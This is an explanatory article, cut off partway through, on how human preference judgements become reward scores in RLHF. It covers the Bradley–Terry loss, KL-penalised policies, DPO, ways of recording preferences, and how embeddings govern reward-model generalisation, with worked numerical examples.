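# How human preferences are encoded for reward models in RLHF, and how text embeddings shape what the models learn

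## How does a human judgement become a reward score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write a rule for good answers that a computer could apply to any question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF collects many such comparisons, fits a reward model to predict them, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people prefer. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions.

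The method started with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and moved on to text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential recipe for chat-style models, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the fine-tuned model's responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team applied reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores and no further human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Those models are long obsolete, but the middle step, which turns comparisons into a number,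 has changed much less.

### From a comparison to a vector

Suppose an annotator sees the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" with two responses. Response A explains that the starch in the loaf slowly recrystallises. Response B says the loaf dries out and recommends keeping it in the fridge, which makes it go stale faster. The annotator picks A. The dataset gains one preference pair, made up of the prompt, A marked "chosen" and B marked "rejected". The pair records only which response the annotator preferred, not whether the choice was easy or whether they noticed the bad advice about the fridge. Ratings, stated strengths of preference and written reasons are other ways to record the same judgement.

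InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which was faster than comparing one pair at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch.

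A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, its base model. The base model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer then revises these vectors using the preceding text, and the last layer's output for a token is called its final-layer hidden state. A language model normally uses a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, to convert this vector into a score for every token that might come next. A reward model needs a single vector for the whole prompt and response. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is usually the hidden state at the last real token. The model reads from left to right, so only the hidden state at that position can draw on the entire text. This vector is the embedding, h.

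Texts with nearby embeddings tend to have related meanings because the model is trained to predict the next token. It uses the same unembedding matrix for every text, so two texts with similar vectors get similar predictions about what follows. "Bread goes stale because" and "A loaf hardens because" are likely to continue in much the same way, so a model that gives them similar vectors can reuse what it has learned. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) take it as known from earlier work that hidden states encode meaning. But two texts can also have nearby embeddings for other reasons, such as both having just ended a polite paragraph. Closeness matters because the reward that a model learns for one response carries over to responses with nearby embeddings, including those no annotator saw.

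People often use "text embedding" to mean something else, the output of a sentence encoder. This is a separate model, typically trained to place texts with similar meanings close together and unrelated texts far apart, so that the distances can be used directly, as in a search engine. Distances between a language model's hidden states are a by-product of its training, and the hidden states change again when reward training updates the layers that produce them. A sentence encoder may well place A and B very close together, since both are short explanations of stale bread, but a reward model needs some direction in which they differ to score them differently.

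### From the vector to a probability

Finding that direction is the job of the score head, a small layer that replaces the unembedding matrix. In its standard form it is one more vector, u, as long as the embedding, and the reward is their dot product:

r = u·h

The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This kind of reward model is called an explicit reward model. InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters; the team found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

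Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only three entries. Let u = (0.5, −0.2, 1.0), let response A have the embedding (1.0, 0.5, 1.2), and let response B have (0.8, 1.0, 0.3). Then A's reward is 0.5 − 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.6, B's is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the reward gap is 1.1.

To compare that gap with the annotator's choice, the training procedure needs a rule that turns gaps into probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, divide top and bottom by the winner's strength, and the formula becomes

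P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The logistic function σ converts the gap between two responses' reward scores into the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first. A gap of 1.1 is about ln 3, so the odds are three to one and the predicted probability is 75%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice.

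| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Weight of the pair in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last column comes from differentiating the loss. Each training step moves u in the direction h_chosen − h_rejected, by an amount proportional to one minus the predicted preference. In the example, the direction is (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and one minus the predicted preference is 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the embeddings held fixed, one step changes u to (0.505, −0.2125, 1.0225). This increases the gap from 1.1 to about 1.13 and the predicted preference from 75.0% to 75.5%. In practice, training usually updates all the layers of the language model as well, so the embeddings also change.

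The model already ranked this pair correctly, but the training step still widened the reward gap. Training on this pair alone would widen the gap indefinitely, because the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of the labelled choice approaches 1. Other data limits the gap. If annotators compare many pairs like this one and choose the A-like response three times in four, the average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly ln 3. A reward gap is therefore meant to represent how often people would choose one response over another. Most pairs get only one label, however, so the model can estimate these frequencies only by pooling pairs with similar embeddings.

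The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both gives A 101.6 and B 100.5, but leaves the gap, the prediction and the loss unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. So a reward of 1.6 has no meaning by itself, and a response with reward 3 to one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with reward 2 to another. InstructGPT's developers had to choose a zero point, so before reinforcement learning they shifted all rewards to make the contractors' own demonstrations average 0. Doubling every reward, however, does change the prediction, because it widens the gap from 1.1 to 2.2 and raises the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A from 75% to 90%.

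### What the score is for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the scores matters.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with above-average scores become more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of a family of such algorithms that go by the name of policy gradient methods. Pushing for reward alone invites trouble, because the policy can drift to odd text on which the reward model was never accurate, and it can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the starting policy π0. Training maximises

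average reward − (1/β) · KL(π‖π0),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy π has moved from π0, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a distribution π* by multiplying each response's starting probability π0(y|x) by exp(βr(x,y)) and dividing by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective for that prompt into (1/β)·log Z(x) − (1/β)·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and vanishes only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

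π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(βr(x,y)).

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged, because the constant cancels out through Z(x). Increasing β, however, magnifies the effect of a reward gap. Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces A three times as often as B, the same ratio that the reward model predicts for human choices. At β = 2, the ratio is nine to one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty weight of 0.05 to train its policies, which makes β equal to 20 and the ratio 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one. At that optimum, B almost never appears, even though one person in four would have preferred it. Real training runs can stop far short of the optimum, but they push the policy in that direction, so a small error in the reward can have a large effect on what the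 policy writes.

Solving the same formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = (1/β)·log[π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of u·h. The prompt-only term cancels in the gap between the two responses' rewards, leaving a loss on the policy's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises that loss directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The quantity (1/β)·log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] is called the implicit reward, and it is high when a response has become much more probable than it was under the starting model. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight of the penalty, the inverse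 of the β used here, so their version reads β·log[π/π0].) Razin and colleagues found that implicit and explicit reward models generalise differently, even when they share the same base model, data and loss and differ only in how they compute the reward.

### Checking a reward model

The standard test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs not seen in training where the chosen response gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half a point, and random guessing scores 50% on average.

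InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a reward model may be able to exceed that rate. A predictor that always sided with the majority would agree with individual contractors more often than they agree with each other, unless they disagreed only on pairs of responses that split them evenly. If the contractors are interchangeable, 72.6% agreement implies a maximum accuracy somewhere between 73%, if all the disagreement is on evenly split pairs, and about 84%, if every pair is equally contentious. InstructGPT's reward models may have been at their limit or more than ten points below it.

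Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. This hardly matters for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, which requires picking the one right response out of four, and then used each model to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy. Benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The benchmark was less informative for reinforcement learning. In tests of 17 reward models with the same policy, low benchmark scores identified the poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy, mostly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

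One reason is that policy gradient methods learn from differences in reward among the responses that the policy actually writes. If a reward model scores good answers far above gibberish but gives every plausible answer nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time about tenfold. They also showed, in a simplified setting, that a policy can learn far more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the role of variance.

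Some ranking mistakes also do less harm than others. If the reward model scores a bad response above a good one but still below the policy's average, the bad response generally gains no probability and the mistake does little harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, built a version of accuracy that does not penalise such mistakes and tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted the gains from reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The experiments used another reward model's score as the "true" quality, so the results measure agreement with a stand-in for people.

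Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether responses that a reward model predicts will win 75% of the time really do. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that better-calibrated reward models tend to be more accurate, but a model can still do well on one measure and not the other.

### Preference rewards beside checkable ones

Developers no longer rely only on rewards learned from preferences. For mathematics and code, they often use a program that checks the result against a known solution or a set of tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a response. A language model judges the response on each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single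 reward. Rubrics show what the score is based on, but the score depends heavily on the model that judges.

Developers also mix these signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks in one reward, and cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that such signals matter in large-scale training. Learned preference rewards are most useful where no checker exists, as with tone, helpfulness or when to refuse. A correct proof or a working program can still be badly explained, so developers may want to reward style or length even where a checker can verify correctness. They also use learned preference rewards outside reinforcement learning, for best-of-n sampling and for filtering training data.

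Shang and colleagues point out that a checkable reward is also a proxy. Rewards for mathematics are usually calculated without checking the intermediate steps, and they can be wrong if the format of the final answer is parsed incorrectly. Unit tests cover only the cases someone wrote.

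## What does each way of recording a preference keep or lose?

Suppose four annotators compare the two answers about stale bread. Annotators 1 and 2 know that a fridge makes bread go stale faster, and think A is much better. Annotator 3 thinks A is slightly better. Annotator 4 slightly prefers B because it at least tells the reader what to do. All four also rate the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4.

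| Annotator | Preference | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A much better | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | A much better | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | A slightly better | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | B slightly better | 3 | 3 |

A developer could record this in at least seven ways. In the next table, Δ is the reward gap r_A − r_B, and C is a third answer that the annotators place between A and B.

| Format | Record | Loss to minimise | Information lost |
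|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | A chosen, B rejected | −log σ(Δ) | The dissenting vote, strength, reasons |
| Soft label | 0.75 | −0.75 log σ(Δ) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ) | Strength, number of voters, reasons |
| Preference strength | "A better", 2 out of 3 | −log σ(Δ − 2) or −2 log σ(Δ) | The dissenting vote, reasons |
| Absolute ratings | 3.5 and 2.0 | (r_A − 3.5)² + (r_B − 2.0)² | Preferences between equally rated answers |
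| Ranking | A, then C, then B | Sum of −log σ(gap) over the three pairs | Distances between the answers |
| Attribute scores | Several ratings per answer | Squared error, summed over attributes | How people trade one attribute for another |
| Written critique | "The fridge advice in B is wrong" | −log probability of the text | Any direct numerical score |

Lambert describes binary labels as the most common practice, even when annotators have used a finer scale.

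### Majority votes and vote shares

With a binary label, a wider gap Δ always lowers the loss. With a soft label of 0.75, the slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest at Δ = ln 3, or about 1.1. At a gap of 2.2, the model predicts that 90% of annotators would choose A. Training on the soft label then shrinks the gap, while training on the binary label still widens it.

In practice, the push appears to cause overfitting. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that on pairs with strong preferences, the training loss fell quickly while the loss on held-out data rose. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss.

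A developer can get the same best gap without soft labels by entering each vote as a separate binary label. With three votes for A and one for B, the losses on the four labels add up to exactly four times the soft-label loss, so the same gap minimizes both. Taking a majority vote changes that gap because it discards annotator 4's vote before training starts. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared training on individual votes with training on soft labels, using photographs that many people had labelled. Individual votes worked as well as soft labels when the full distribution of votes was available, and better when there were only a few votes per photograph. Preference pairs rarely have more than a few votes, so the same might hold for reward models, but these experiments tested only images.

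Some datasets include individual votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from the votes in three public datasets, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. A vote share hides how many people voted, since three votes out of four and 75 out of 100 both become 0.75. The number matters because four annotators would split 3–1 in favour of A a quarter of the time even if the wider population were evenly divided.

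Whether a soft label is appropriate also depends on why people disagree. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers models that judge single steps of a mathematical solution, with soft labels estimated from eight sampled continuations of each step. After the developers filtered out unreliable data, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. They reason that a step is either right or wrong, so a label of 0.75 on a correct step only adds noise. One could say much the same about the fridge advice, which is bad however many annotators like it. Preferring practical tips to chemistry, however, is a matter of taste.

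### How strong is the preference?

A vote share treats annotators 1 and 3 alike, though one finds A much better and the other only slightly better. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, used such grades to set a margin m, and changed the loss to

−log σ(Δ − m).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one version of the margins as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the combined verdict on the bread answers is "better", then at a gap of 1.1 the pair has a weight of 0.71 in the update, compared with 0.25 without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap well after the model has the order right.

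The margin made Meta's reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, but it also pushed the scores towards two extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin from the next generation because it helped less as the data grew. According to Lambert, margins haven't become standard practice.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the loss by the graded strength of the preference, m, giving −m log σ(Δ). A "much better" pair then counts as if it were included three times. At a gap of 1.1, the bread pair would have a weight of 0.5. No finite gap minimizes the loss with either the margin or the multiplier, because both losses still treat the direction of the preference as certain.

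In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn the grades into soft labels instead. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Their theory's one assumption is that the labels average out to the true share of people who prefer the response. Coarse and fine scales then have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data the choice of scale would make no difference. With limited data, a finer scale produces less noisy labels, and in their experiments it led to more accurate reward models. Including some tied pairs also helped.

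That assumption is hard for annotators to satisfy. If all four found A slightly better, the vote share would be 100%, but their grades would average 75%. A single reward gap can't represent both how many people prefer A and how strongly each of them prefers it. Liu and colleagues deal with this by instructing annotators to estimate what other people think, which annotators may not be good at.

Afsharrad and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that somebody has to make up the margins, multipliers and probabilities. Their method learns cut-off points between the grades from the data. Suppose it learns that "better" covers gaps from 1 to 3. The predicted probability of the label "better" is then

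σ(3 − Δ) − σ(1 − Δ),

which peaks at Δ = 2. So a middling grade has a finite best gap even if it comes from one annotator. The top grade has no upper cut-off and still pushes the gap up. If the model can fit every training label, the rewards and cut-offs can also grow together without limit, so training needs a penalty to hold them down. The method matched or beat the hand-set losses on several benchmarks, and it predicted held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time.

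Before applying any of these losses, the developer has to combine grades from several people. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. With preferences for A as positive numbers, the bread pair has the grades 3, 3, 1 and −1, so the procedure keeps 3, 3 and 1 and records a 2, for "better". Annotator 4's preference for B is again lost. The team also dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest grades were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878. Some of that increase may come from removing careless work, but the procedure would raise κ even if every disagreement were sincere. It also removes many of the pairs on which the reward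 gap ought to be small.

Grades may mean different things to different groups of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that grades from annotators at one vendor, Scale AI, clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those from annotators at another, Translated, clustered around no preference. The two groups worked on different prompts, so the vendors may not explain the whole difference.

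### Ratings, rankings and written reasons

Absolute ratings can show whether both answers are bad, which comparisons alone can't. In the bread example, the average ratings are 3.5 for A and 2.0 for B, and the model learns to predict them by minimising the squared error. Its scores are on the same scale as the ratings, so each one is meaningful by itself, and a developer can, for instance, discard training data that scores below 3. Bradley–Terry rewards have no such scale, and those from a HelpSteer2 model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark.

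Ratings are coarse, however. Annotators 3 and 4 rate both answers 3, so their slight preferences are lost. This seems to be common, since annotators consistently preferred one of two HelpSteer2 responses in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. A developer can turn ratings into preference pairs by labeling the higher-rated response "chosen", but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had poor results when they tried this.

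HelpSteer2's annotators rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. A reward model can predict all five if its score head has five outputs. Response B might then get a high score for coherence and a low one for correctness, which is more informative than a single low score. But reinforcement learning needs one reward, so somebody has to choose how to weight the five scores, and the ratings don't show how much correctness people would give up for a shorter answer. Each output may also fail to track the attribute it is named after.

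A ranking keeps the order of several responses but not the distances between them. The record "A, then C, then B" is the same whether C is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as B. Meta's annotators sometimes produced such rankings for Llama 3 by editing the chosen response to improve it, which gave the order edited, chosen, rejected. Developers usually split a ranking into pairs, but they can also treat it as a series of choices, first A out of all three and then C out of the remaining two. This is the Plackett–Luce model, and it gives the ranking the probability

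e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_C) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)).

With two responses it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Of these records, only a written critique can mention the fridge. A language model can learn to write such critiques, ending with a verdict, as it learns any other text, by predicting the next token.

HelpSteer2 has ratings, graded preferences and written reasons for the same responses, so the three formats can be compared fairly cleanly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on each format and tested them on the 2,985 pairs in the RewardBench benchmark.

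| Training target | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Preference direction only | 91.5 |
| Preference direction with a margin | 91.5 |
| Preference direction, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences multiplied by strength | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by a verdict | 88.1 |
| Verdict alone, generated as text | 90.0 |

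Sampling error on these scores is roughly half a point, so the best rating model and the best model trained only on preferences perform about equally well. Combining ratings and preferences worked slightly better than using either alone, which fits the finding that each contains information the other lacks. Written reasons gave the worst results. The team suspects that comparing two responses at once is harder than scoring them separately, and notes that the dataset had only about 6,600 examples. The benchmark, RewardBench, is another reason for caution. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later stopped using it because top models were scoring above 95% and formatting revealed some of the right answers.

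Critiques looked more promising in their later work, where the model learned to write its own through reinforcement learning. A 49-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote a critique before scoring each response reached 84.2% on a newer benchmark, RM-Bench, while the best conventional reward model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 82.4%. The two had different base models, so the critiques may not account for the whole gain. Writing critiques also took more than 100 times as much computation per score, which matters in reinforcement learning because the reward model may have to score millions of responses.

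Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback outside language, in movement and driving tasks, and found that the best kind depended on the task.

### Grades as a probability distribution

A model trained on average ratings gives the same score to an answer that everyone finds mediocre and to one that half the annotators love and half hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for every grade on an ordered scale. It needs no separate score head, because a language model already assigns probabilities to tokens, and the grades can be tokens. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a grade drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

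P(A beats B) = Σ_s p_A(s) · P(grade of B is below s).

Suppose the model predicts that A is bad, normal or good with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and that B is bad, normal or good with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The probability that A is normal and B is bad is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability that A is good and B is normal or bad is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. So A wins with probability 0.60, B wins with probability 0.12, and they tie with probability 0.28. Training increases the probability that the chosen response wins.

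Preference pairs are enough to train this model, but they don't ensure that a response it grades "good" is one people would call good. The loss pushes chosen responses towards the top grade and rejected ones towards the bottom, even when both are fine. To give the scores an absolute meaning, the developers added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses, and trained the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. This barely affected accuracy. Averaged over four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.4% without the extra labels and 70.3% with them, and a 72-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% without them and 73.8% with them.

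The paper also presents the spread of the distribution as a measure of uncertainty, and says it can capture disagreement among annotators. A distribution can represent such disagreement, but a model trained on one binary label per pair could learn about it only by pooling labels from similar pairs, because a single label doesn't show whether annotators disagreed.

### When only the order matters

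Soft labels, grades and ratings all help a model learn the size of the reward gap. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that getting the size right is often unnecessary. In best-of-n sampling, any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards, such as cubing them, leaves the choice unchanged. They propose aiming for order consistency, which means that the reward model ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Since nobody observes the true reward, they train the model to match annotators' noisy orderings, and they prove that a close match is enough under certain conditions. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss also serves this goal, but it involves getting the preference probabilities right as well, which is harder.

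Their alternative is an ordinary binary classifier that predicts whether a response won or lost its comparison from that response's embedding alone, with no information about the other response. The reward is the classifier's output before the logistic function turns it into a probability. In the bread example, A won three of the four votes, so its fitted reward is ln 3. B won one, so its reward is −ln 3. The order is right, but the gap is 2.2, twice the Bradley–Terry gap. Anyone who read it as a Bradley–Terry gap would expect 90% of people to prefer A.

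An order-consistent reward model ranks responses correctly but can distort the gaps between their rewards. This doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, the best policy depends on the size of the gaps. If the model doubles every gap, a developer can correct for it by doubling the weight of the penalty, but changing the weight can't correct for a model that stretches some gaps and shrinks others. Order consistency is therefore too weak a standard for this kind of reinforcement learning.

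Sun, Shen and Ton ran more than 12,000 experiments, training only small scoring models on top of embeddings from six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, with an error rate that varied from 5% to 38%, and also used it to score the response each trained model picked as the best of 500. Bradley–Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better with noisier labels. Human data probably falls in the noisier range. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training contractors would imply an error rate of about 16%, if disagreements came only from independent mistakes that were equally likely on every pair.

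The experiments also varied which responses the simulated annotators compared. People make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and Sun, Shen and Ton calculate that, in a simple model, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Comparing answers to different prompts, such as an answer about bread with an answer about income tax, can increase the spread. Reward models trained on these mixed pairs were better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was large when the same-prompt answers were similar in quality, and shrank when they were the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt were about as close in quality as those picked to be similar, so ordinary datasets may well have too little spread in quality.

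But the simulated annotators only had to compare two numbers, whereas a person might have no idea whether a good answer about bread is better than a decent one about income tax. And if the stand-in reward model was trained on pairs with the same prompt, as is usual, its zero point for each prompt is arbitrary. Its labels for pairs with different prompts could partly reflect those zero points.

### What response time adds

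People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times can record the strength of a preference without anyone asking about it. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help a model adapt to new users. The model learns in context, meaning that it predicts a user's next choice from some of their past choices in its input, without further training. They prove that a simple version of this model, given only binary choices, can remain wrong about some users however many choices it is given.

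Let x be the difference between the embeddings of two responses, and let θ be the weights that define the user's reward, so that the reward gap is θ·x. Let z record each choice as +1 or −1. To estimate θ, the model averages z·x over the user's past choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix learned from other users. Suppose x is a single number that always equals 1. The average choice is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1, 0.76 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 4. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the correct estimate for a user with θ = 1, but only 2.1 for a user with θ = 4. Because the average grows more slowly than θ, no single multiplier works for every user, and more choices don't help. When x has many dimensions, this mismatch can also distort the direction of the estimated θ, so the model may rank responses in the wrong order.

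The paper's impossibility theorem for adaptation from binary labels covers only one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in real transformers, with a fixed linear step to decode the result. The introduction overstates this result by calling such adaptation "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures". If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, they do contain the missing information. The user with θ = 1 picks the better response 73% of the time and the user with θ = 4 picks it 98% of the time, so ordinary logistic regression could tell them apart given enough varied comparisons.

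Response time makes the job easy enough for the simple model. The argument uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap Δ, plus random noise, until it reaches +1/2 or −1/2 and the person chooses. If one ignores the times, this is the same as the logistic choice rule behind the Bradley–Terry model, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out. The times add something new because

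average choice = tanh(Δ/2), and average time = tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ).

Dividing the first by the second cancels the squashing and leaves 2Δ. When Δ doubles from 4 to 8, the probability of choosing the better response rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but the average time falls by nearly half. The model needs only one fixed matrix for all users when it takes this ratio as input.

The proof assumes that rewards are linear in features the model already has, and that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide. It also assumes that many people with identical tastes answer each question, so that their choices and response times average out. The "new user" is therefore a new group of users with the same tastes.

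In simulations, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from 69.4% to 87.5% on unfamiliar users but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on familiar ones. Sun, Xu and Wei also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 past choices available, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5%.

Neither test involved judging text. Someone who compares two long answers probably spends most of the time reading, so response time may reflect the answers' length and the person's reading speed more than hesitation. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a loss that tolerates small errors in the model of response times, but reading time could introduce a large one. Sun, Xu and Wei acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

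### Who supplies the labels?

Few outsiders can test these formats on the data that leading developers use. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences are in the HelpSteer series. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons and covers general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them independently graded each comparison and wrote a short reason for their grade. The licence allows commercial use.

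Data like this is expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor, with about six weeks of deliveries, costs around $500,000, and expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use labels written by AI or a reward model someone else trained.

AI labels have been common in public datasets since 2023, when UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. Two datasets from 2024, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, combine human and AI labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues object that AI-labelled data can only be as good as the model that labels it. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on human data, and it tends to rate its own responses higher. Newer models are probably better judges, but they could still be biased towards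 their own writing.

AI labels have clearly replaced human labels for many smaller teams. Lambert writes that the balance between the two is unknown for the latest models from the leading developers. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in May 2025, although they had the strongest AI labellers available.

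## How do embeddings decide which unseen responses gain reward?

Even a large preference dataset covers only a tiny share of the responses that a policy will write during reinforcement learning, so the reward model has to generalise to score the rest. For a linear score head on fixed embeddings, a short calculation gives exactly how much training on one preference pair changes the reward of an unseen response. Razin and colleagues used this calculation and a similar one for implicit reward models to explain why explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently.

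### The effect of one training step

A training step on a preference pair moves the score head u to

u + ηg(h_chosen − h_rejected),

where η is the learning rate and g is one minus the predicted preference for the chosen response. Take any other response, to the same prompt or a different one, and call its embedding h. Its reward was u·h before the step. Taking the dot product of the new head with h and subtracting the old reward leaves

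change in reward = ηg · h·(h_chosen − h_rejected).

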